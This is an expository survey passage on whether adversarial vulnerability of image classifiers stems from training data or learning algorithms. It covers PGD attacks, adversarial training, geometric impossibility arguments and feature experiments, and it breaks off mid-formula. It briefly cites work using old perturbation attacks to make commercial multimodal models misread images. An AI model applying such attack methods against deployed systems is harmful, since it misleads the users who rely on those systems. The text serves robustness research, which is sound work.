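# Whether adversarial non-robustness originates in the training data or in the learning algorithm

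## What the question means and how it can be tested

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier changes its answer. Most of the research concerns images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. They shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), and people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

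Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, changes the score by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the score grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values, so changing each by 0.007 shifts the score by roughly a thousand times the average weight magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to explain most of the problem. The calculation alone does not show that they were right, because the score on the unaltered image may also grow with n. The distance between that score and the threshold at which the classification changes depends on both the data and the training, and the dispute is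 about which of these is responsible.

Models have remained vulnerable to adversarial examples over several generations. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used attack techniques about a decade old to make commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misread subtly altered images.

### Measuring robustness

Researchers mostly measure perturbation size in one of two ways. Euclidean length, written l2, is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity limit is 8/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The usual l2 limit is 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to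 1. The l-infinity limit allows perturbations with a Euclidean length more than three times that, because a CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a length of about 1.7.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation found within a size limit. Nobody can try every allowed perturbation of an image, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

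The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that it is the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. PGD starts from a random point within the limit. At each step it computes how the network's loss (the error measure that training minimises) responds to each pixel, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that a gradient-based search will not find a much worse perturbation, though an isolated one could still exist.

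Adversarial training defends a network by using the same search during training. At every step, it replaces the training images with adversarial examples of the current network, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. With this method, Mądry and colleagues got a CIFAR-10 network to 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255; ordinary training of that architecture gave 95.2% clean accuracy. Results have improved a good deal since. The most robust CIFAR-10 model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images.

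These benchmarks assume that the altered image still fits its original label. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, include this condition in their definition of an adversarial example, which must lie within the size limit, be put in the same class as the original by a person, and be misclassified by a classifier that gets the original right. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that about 10% of the images that AutoAttack produced against their best network at 8/255 no longer fit the original label. So 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at that limit, and some predictions are wrongly recorded as failures.

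### The best classifier and the one that training finds

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each image its most probable label, based on the true probabilities of images and labels occurring together. No other classifier makes fewer errors on average. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, but researchers can construct artificial datasets with known probabilities. The definition doesn't involve perturbations, so the Bayes-optimal classifier can be robust or fragile, depending on the data.

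The same data can allow both a robust and a non-robust Bayes-optimal classifier, because data only constrain a classifier where they occur. Petersen and Zech give an example in which every data point lies on one straight line through the origin, with positive labels on one side of the origin and negative labels on the other. A boundary that crosses the line at a right angle classifies everything correctly, and a data point at distance 1 from the origin is also at distance 1 from the boundary. If the boundary is tilted until it almost runs along the line, it still meets the line only at the origin, so it still makes no errors. But if the classifier's weights are 0.1 along the line and 0.9 across it, the same data point is only 0.11 from the boundary, and a small push off the line changes its predicted label. Both classifiers are Bayes-optimal, so selecting for accuracy alone does not favor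 the robust one.

A learner's implicit bias is the tendency of its training method to choose some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that this bias matters so much for neural networks because they often have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so a huge number of weight settings fit the data. Theorists usually study the bias through gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, because a smooth path is easier to analyse than a series of discrete steps.

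Implicit bias is not always harmful. When a straight boundary can separate the data, gradient flow on a linear classifier approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, which is the robust boundary in the example of the line. But theorists have proved that gradient flow on some two-layer networks converges to fragile solutions even though robust ones exist.

### Three claims that often run together

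"It comes from the data" can mean that no accurate classifier for the data is robust. On this view, even the Bayes-optimal boundary passes close to most images, so any learner that becomes accurate also becomes non-robust. Arguments for this often appeal to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. The claim is very strong, and a single robust classifier as accurate as the non-robust ones would refute it.

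The same phrase can also mean something weaker, which this report will call the feature account. On this account, robust classifiers exist, but the data also contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and a learner trained only for accuracy will use them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to models' "sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is not special to a classifier. The ordinary training loss rewards any pattern that correlates with the label, whether or not people can see it.

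The training account holds that robust and equally accurate classifiers exist but that training fails to find them. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for this possibility early on, writing that a large enough network can represent a function that resists perturbations, but that the theorem that guarantees this does not establish whether a training algorithm will find it. Vardi lists as an open problem why gradient methods tend to find non-robust networks even when robust ones exist.

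The feature account and the training account differ mainly on whether a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. If robustness requires discarding useful information, then training for accuracy helps explain why classifiers are fragile. If a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy, then training for accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, and part of it must lie in how the learning algorithm selects among equally accurate rules.

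### Two controlled comparisons

All three claims predict that an ordinary network will be fragile after ordinary training on photographs, so another demonstration of this is not evidence for one claim over the others. To distinguish between them, an experiment has to hold either the data or the learner fixed and change the other.

One test is to train different learners on the same data. If two learners reach the same accuracy on the same images and only one is fragile, then a learner can be accurate on those images without being fragile. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, ran this test on artificial images whose Bayes-optimal classifier they knew to be robust. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were fragile, while one type of support vector machine, an older method that looks for a boundary far from the training examples, was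 robust.

Equal accuracy matters in this comparison. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, the support vector machine was again more robust than the networks, but its accuracy was on average 7% lower, so a defender of the feature account can reply that it had failed to pick up some useful but brittle patterns. If no learner in an experiment is robust, the cause may be the data or a fault that all the learners share, such as training by gradient descent. A learner also combines an architecture, loss function, optimizer, starting weights and stopping time. A support vector machine differs from a convolutional network in nearly all of these, so comparing the two can rule out the data as the cause without showing which part of the network's training is responsible.

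One test is to change the data and keep the training procedure the same. If the resulting classifier is robust, the procedure does not inevitably produce fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 to remove the brittle features, and a network trained on the result in the ordinary way was noticeably more robust on the original test images. However, they made the altered images with the help of an adversarially trained network, so the new dataset also reflects what that network had learned. A network that stayed fragile on data without brittle features would instead point towards the training procedure as the source.

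| Claim | Same data, different learner | Same learner, different data |
|---|---|---|
| No accurate classifier is robust | Every accurate learner is fragile | Robustness is possible only if the new data admit an accurate, robust classifier |
| Accurate learners use brittle features | A learner that ignores these features is robust but less accurate | Ordinary training gives robustness once the features are gone |
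| Training misses robust, equally accurate classifiers | Some other learner is robust and just as accurate | Ordinary training can stay fragile even without brittle features |

### Why the causes need not divide into shares

Suppose a network is fragile only because its data contain brittle patterns and its training method relies on them when it could do as well without them. Removing the patterns would eliminate the fragility, and so would replacing the method. A tally of causes would therefore attribute 100% of the fragility to the data and also 100% to the training method.

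*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses data that fall into k clusters, with each of two classes covering several clusters. A robust network for this task exists, with a separate hidden neuron for each cluster. Gradient descent on the two class labels instead makes each neuron respond to an average of many clusters, and perturbations about √k times smaller than those the robust network can withstand are enough to fool the resulting network. When the same kind of inputs are labelled by cluster instead of class, gradient descent on a two-layer network does find a robust solution. An experimenter who saw only that new labels restored robustness might well blame the data, even though a robust classifier also exists for the old labels.

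The cause can also differ from one adversarial example to the next. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish attacks that change predictive features from adversarial bugs, which exploit a flaw in one trained network without changing any predictive feature. In attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found that bugs made up a sizeable share at small perturbation sizes, while attacks on predictive features dominated at larger ones. They expect a continuum between the two types. Any estimate of the percentage due to each type would therefore depend on the perturbation size. Ilyas and colleagues also say explicitly that their findings leave room for causes other than brittle features.

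### What the answer changes in practice

If no accurate classifier is robust, the only decision left is how much accuracy to give up. If the feature account is right, researchers could change the images or labels, or train the classifier to ignore particular changes to its input, as adversarial training does. There is reason to expect that these methods would reduce accuracy. If the training account is right, that loss is avoidable, and researchers should focus on optimizers, architectures and regularization (penalties that steer training towards some solutions).

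The accuracy lost with current defences is consistent with both accounts. Bunzel found that 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models had, on average, 7.6 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The loss could come from giving up useful features or from a shortcoming of adversarial training. Scaling up existing methods looks unpromising, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

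Changing the training data can fix non-robustness even when it originates in the learning algorithm. In the clustered data that Li and colleagues study, the non-robustness comes from how gradient descent learns from coarse labels, and finer labels fix it without any change to gradient descent.

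## Whether accurate and robust classifiers exist for image data

Several theorems seem to prove that every accurate image classifier is fragile. They apply to any classifier, whatever its design or training, because they depend only on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If that were true, no training method could make an accurate classifier robust, and that would settle the dispute.

### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

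Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, first model images as points on the unit sphere in n dimensions. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each class, and at least one region covers no more than half of the surface. A correctly classified image in that region is safe from perturbations of length ε only if it is more than ε from the region's border.

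There is very little room for such images. Everything outside the region covers at least half of the sphere. Suppose its border moves outwards by ε. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a set can grow in this way, guarantees that it then covers at least as much as a half-sphere would after the same growth. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a half-sphere that grows by a small ε covers almost everything. What remains for safe images is at most this fraction of the surface:

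√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For CIFAR-10 images, n is 3,072. If ε is 0.1, the fraction is about one part in seven million.

Most of a class's images could still lie in the tiny safe area, so in the last step Shafahi and colleagues convert area into probability. They multiply the safe fraction of the area by the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere. If this relative density is 2, fewer than one image in three million is safe, but if it is ten million, the theorem guarantees nothing.

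Real images lie in a cube rather than a sphere, because each pixel value is between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube, again with a density factor. If ten classes together fill the CIFAR-10 cube evenly and a classifier assigns a tenth of the cube to each, their formula guarantees that at least 94% of a class is misclassified or vulnerable at the usual l2 limit of 0.5. At the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, the guarantee falls to 13%. They note that some regions of the cube come close to this weak bound, so a better proof would not improve it much. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the most common benchmark, even for data spread as evenly as possible.

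The theorem counts an altered image as adversarial even if a person would agree that its class had changed. Another version of the argument avoids this by starting from the classifier's mistakes. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) explains that if a classifier errs on a fixed share of inputs, and every set of that size has a wide enough border zone, most inputs lie close to a mistake. This version still needs an assumption about how the data are distributed.

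### Whether images are spread out enough

Photographs are far from evenly spread over the cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while most points in the cube look like static. If every pixel value had to stay within 0.1 of its neighbour's, the images would fill less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. The density factor would then exceed 10²⁰⁰⁰, leaving no guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if images lie on an infinitely thin surface, adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface and makes the density finite, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. But if the noise is too faint to notice, the thickened surface has very little volume, so the density factor is still very large.

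Shafahi and colleagues also show that a large number of pixels does not by itself make robustness harder. They enlarged the handwritten digits in MNIST, which are 28 pixels on each side, by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier then grows by exactly a factor of b, as does the Euclidean length of the image. Adversarially trained networks followed this scaling, but ordinary networks became far more fragile on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to "the weakness of the training process". This is good evidence that non-robustness comes from the learning algorithm rather than the data, because the enlarged digits contain the same information as the small ones.

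Shafahi and colleagues' other comparison supports the view that non-robustness originates in the data. CIFAR-10 images have almost as many pixel values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They think this is partly because photographs are more varied than digits and so less densely packed. That is plausible, but they measured particular networks rather than the limit for all classifiers, so a failure of training could produce the same gap.

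Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the geometric argument around. Suppose that a robust classifier does exist. Take the region that it assigns to one class and peel off an outer layer of thickness ε. In high dimensions nearly all the volume is in the peel. If the data fit in a ball of radius 1, what remains is at most exp(−nε) of the original region, and every robustly classified image of that class must lie in it. At the l2 limit of 0.5, rescaled to such a ball, this comes to about 10⁻²⁴ of the region for CIFAR-10. So a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a very small volume. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated". (Confusingly, "concentration of measure" is the standard name for the geometric effect that makes spread-out data vulnerable.)

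Even if each class is concentrated in a small volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could occupy the same volume. Pal and colleagues therefore add the condition that images of one class rarely fall within 2ε of the small sets that hold the others. Under this condition, a classifier that assigns each class its own small set plus a margin of ε is robust. In one of their examples, the first class clusters tightly around a point on a sphere and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two classes robustly. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to this example because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

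Pal and colleagues argue mainly from human vision that natural images are concentrated. People classify images robustly, so a robust classifier exists, so the images must be concentrated. They first write that natural image distributions "might be concentrated" and soon afterwards treat this as known. Because the argument assumes that a robust classifier exists, it can't also be independent evidence that one does. Measurements of dimension offer some separate support for concentration. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates that MNIST varies in slightly more than 10 independent directions and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in about 40, although an ImageNet picture has around 200,000 pixel values. Data like that occupy almost no volume, but this doesn't show whether the classes are far enough apart.

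### Distances between differently labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet grouped into nine classes).

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual l-infinity limit |
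|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The distance between images with different labels has to be more than twice the attacker's limit, since an attacker could otherwise move two of them to the same point. All four datasets meet this condition. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps at some pixel, while the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8. Yang and colleagues left out a few faulty examples, such as duplicate images with conflicting labels.

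If the classes are separated, a robust classifier exists. Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes, and let the classifier assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An image from the cat class is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so the classification doesn't change. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on how far an attacker can move an image.

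However, building this classifier requires every cat picture that could turn up. Someone who has only the training images can apply the rule to those, which protects a small zone around each one, but most new images fall outside these zones.

As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell to 0.125, still four times the attack limit, and the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. So the same argument yields a robust classifier even for random labels, which nobody could predict for a new image. The separation in CIFAR-10 seems to reflect mostly how far apart any two photographs are in pixel space, and much less the differences between classes such as cats and dogs.

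The measurements do rule out conflicting labels in these datasets at the usual perturbation limits. Yang and colleagues also checked that standard networks can represent a robust solution. A network trained with access to the test set reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because this is memorization, it leaves open whether such a network can learn a robust solution without the test set. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not inherent". That claim is stronger than distances within a sample can support, though they acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

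### How high robust accuracy can go

The Bayes error is the share of inputs that even the Bayes-optimal classifier gets wrong. For unaltered CIFAR-10 images it must be small, since ordinary classifiers already reach 99.5% accuracy. An attacker can add to this unavoidable error, because if a cat image and a dog image can be moved to the same point, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Researchers can estimate the error under attack by pairing up nearby images from different classes, a calculation known as optimal transport. According to Yang and colleagues, two groups did this for standard datasets and found no unavoidable error at typical perturbation sizes. That would make 100% robust accuracy possible in principle, but the estimate has the same weakness as the distance measurements, because a finite sample may not include the close pairs.

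Other evidence suggests that the maximum achievable robust accuracy is lower. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and extrapolated the results. The extrapolated curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the l-infinity limit of 8/255, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Three members of the team also classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Assuming people would classify all the remaining images correctly, average human accuracy comes to 90.46%. This figure is better read as an upper bound than as a measurement, because the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might reduce their accuracy further.

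Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images to be invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. These images make up nearly 3% of the whole test set. In the table above, the nearest training image with a different label is always at least 54 brightness steps away, yet 8 steps were enough to make people see a different animal or vehicle in some pictures. Distances within the sample therefore overstate how far apart the classes are.

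The best networks are still well short of 90%. In April 2026, RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these tests, ranked the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% is for a modified version of that network, and RobustBench lowers it to 73.10% based on a more effective attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a defence that makes random choices during classification, but that result comes from a variant of AutoAttack for randomized defences, so it can't be ranked against the others. With the invalid images removed, the top-ranked network scores 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

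The strongest claim, that no accurate classifier is robust, has little support at the usual perturbation limits. Some robust error on CIFAR-10 is probably unavoidable, perhaps 10% under the standard test. But no plausible amount of unavoidable error explains why an ordinarily trained network in the experiments of Yang and colleagues had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### Limits set by data, computation and network size

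Training may fail to produce a robust classifier even if one exists. There may be too few examples to identify it, finding it may take too long, or the network may be too small to represent it.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the first possibility with two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. If each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size and the noise in each coordinate, σ, is much larger, close to the fourth root of d, a learner can still classify new points well by using a single labelled example as its weights. This works because the signal adds up across the coordinates to about d, while the noise partly cancels and reaches only about σ²√d.

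An l-infinity attacker benefits from the noise in the weights because its effects do not cancel in this way. The attacker can shift every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the score by roughly ε × σ × d. This change outgrows the signal as d increases. Averaging over more examples shrinks the noise, but it takes about σ² examples, or roughly √d, to reduce it to the size of the signal. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also gives a minimum of order √d for robust learning in this model. For data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10, that is about 55 times as many examples as accuracy requires.

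This supports the data side of the dispute, but the problem is too small a sample, since the underlying distribution allows a robust classifier. Results from adversarial training fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was robust on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust test accuracy of one related method from 48.6% to 52.3%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. But a lack of data does not explain the fragility of ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues' ordinary network had 0% robust accuracy on its own training images, even though it had been trained on their correct labels and a robust fit was possible.

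Even with plenty of data, finding a robust classifier could require too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a two-class task that a simple linear classifier can learn accurately. A robust classifier also exists, and a learner with unlimited computing time could find it from relatively few examples. But no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model, where a learner can use only estimated averages over the data, can find a classifier that withstands even small perturbations. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later derived a similar result from a standard cryptographic assumption, which extends the hardness to algorithms outside that model.

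These results favour the training account, since a robust classifier exists and the learner fails to find it. They also remove some of the hope that better training would solve the problem, because on such a task no practical change of optimizer or architecture would help. Nobody has shown that photographs are like these constructed tasks. Human vision is evidence that robust classification can be fast, but it doesn't show how hard it is to learn from 50,000 labelled pictures.

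Bubeck and Sellke relate a network's size to its Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance moved in the input. If the constant is low, small perturbations have small effects. They prove that if a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p). Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit them at all.

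The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips. On the data the theorem covers, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches all n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For there to be a fair chance that at least one of them matches the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

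Bubeck and Sellke applied this to real datasets, using rough guesses of the data's true dimension. For MNIST they predicted that robustness needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters, and earlier experiments had found that it appears between about 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet they predicted 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about 10⁹. They call the comparison highly speculative. The predictions also depend on the noise assumption, because without noise a small, smooth network might fit the data perfectly.

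Later work extended the theorem to more networks and inputs. The original proof limits the size of the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks can break the law without that limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations obey the law whatever their weights, up to a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extended the law to inputs with more frequent extreme values. On such inputs, the guarantee is weaker for very large networks, and the number of parameters that a smooth fit provably needs drops from about nd to about n√d.

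The law implies that a network's architecture prevents robustness when the network is too small, but size does not seem to be the main problem on CIFAR-10. Multiplying its 50,000 training images by 3,072 pixel values gives an estimate of about 150 million parameters needed, which is probably far too high because the true dimension of the images is much lower. Bartoldson and colleagues compared networks with 267 million and 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, and the smaller one was about 1 percentage point more robust. Large networks can also be non-robust. Peter cites work on random-feature models, which train only the last layer and stay non-robust however many parameters they have. The two-layer networks that gradient flow makes fragile can also have more than enough neurons for a robust solution.

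## Predictive features that small perturbations can reverse

If accurate and robust classifiers exist for photographs, we still need to explain why ordinary training produces accurate but fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to predictive patterns in the photographs that small perturbations can reverse. Their experiments are striking, but concluding from the results that the data is the cause takes several more steps.

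### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They shift and scale f so that its average over the data is 0 and the average of its square is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, where E is the average over images and their labels. This means that f tends to be positive on one class and negative on the other.

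Now suppose an attacker can add any perturbation δ within a size limit. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some positive γ. Such a feature still predicts the label after the attacker has done the most damage possible to every image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but not the second.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. In ordinary training, a brittle feature with a usefulness of 0.5 helps as much as a robust one with the same usefulness, but in adversarial training, a feature that the attacker can reverse increases the loss.

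*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out a gap in the definition. Let g be a robust feature that equals the label, and let h be a number that is unrelated to the label but changes a lot under tiny perturbations. The combination (g + h)/√2 has a correlation of about 0.7 with the label, and an attacker can reverse it by changing h. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though h predicts nothing. If a network used this combination, better training could remove the flaw without any loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but argue that their experiments exclude them.

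### Training images with some features removed

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, on CIFAR-10 against l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. For each training image, they recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer. Then they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, using 1,000 steps of gradient descent, so that it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the adjusted image the label of the first image.

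The starting image is chosen at random, so its class is unrelated to the label it ends up with, and any pattern left over from it should not help predict that label. This reasoning assumes that the adjustment does not also alter patterns that the robust network ignores. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Most images in the resulting non-robust dataset still look like their starting images, so their labels seem wrong to people.

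The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

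Networks trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset were fairly robust, though most of that robustness disappeared in later tests with stronger attacks. The pattern was the same for networks whose architecture differed from that of the network used to filter the images, so the altered images do not merely encode one network's weights.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this dataset as a counterexample to the claim that ResNets, stochastic gradient descent or excess parameters produce fragile networks on every dataset. All three were present, and the network became more robust. The counterexample seems right if the robustness is real, but it does not rule out the narrower claim that these factors lead to a fragile solution on the original photographs when a robust one was available.

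Networks trained on the altered images also lacked much of the filter network's robustness. For a version of the dataset that started from noise, robust accuracy at the 0.25 limit was 77% on the altered training images, 62% on altered test images and 48% on the original test images. So part of the loss is ordinary overfitting, and part comes from the difference between altered and original images.

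### Images relabelled with the attacker's target

The better-known experiment trains a network only on adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used a PGD attack to alter the image to make an ordinary ResNet-50, the source network, classify it as that class. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had an l2 length of at most 0.5, so people still see the original object. The researchers then labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

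In one version they chose the target classes at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so the target was "deer" for every cat and "dog" for every deer.

| Training labels | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-rule targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks also reached 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed rule on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

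The fixed rule is the harder test. Each training image labelled "deer" is a picture of a cat plus a perturbation that moves the source network towards "deer". A new network could learn to associate "deer" with either the cat shapes or the pattern in the perturbation. Shown a real photograph of a deer, it would answer "dog" if it had learned the shapes and "deer" if it had learned the perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the new network's answer matched the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the perturbations, even though the shapes predicted its training labels perfectly well.

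This result also addresses Goh's combined feature. If the attack had changed only the useless number h, the robust part g would have stayed paired with the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on real photographs. That happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained source network. The new network then matched the true class on 5.8% of test images and the shifted class on 65.5%.

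They also used the fixed-rule dataset to study transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. They trained five architectures on the dataset, and those that scored higher on real photographs were also more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that networks share brittle features, although five architectures are few, and a bias common to their training could also produce transfer. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial bugs that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, which fits the same trend.

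### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how accurate classification can produce fragility. The model has two Gaussian classes with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is therefore the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. A coordinate gets more weight if it separates the class centres widely, and much more weight if the points vary little around those centres.

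Two coordinates are enough to show the effect. Suppose the class centres lie at 1 and −1 in the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at 0.1 and −0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The coordinates are equally informative, because both centres are two standard deviations from zero in each, but the best weights are 4 and 40. With these weights, the classifier errs on about 0.2% of points, and an l2 perturbation of 0.2 can move a point from its class centre to the boundary. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate errs on 2.3% of points, but moving a point from its class centre to the boundary takes a perturbation of length 1.

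The data measure distance in standard deviations, so to speak, and the attacker pays in Euclidean length. The second coordinate is cheap to change and yet highly informative. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general result for an attacker who pays a price C for longer perturbations and tries to raise the fitted model's loss. A direction in which the data have variance s adds

(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1

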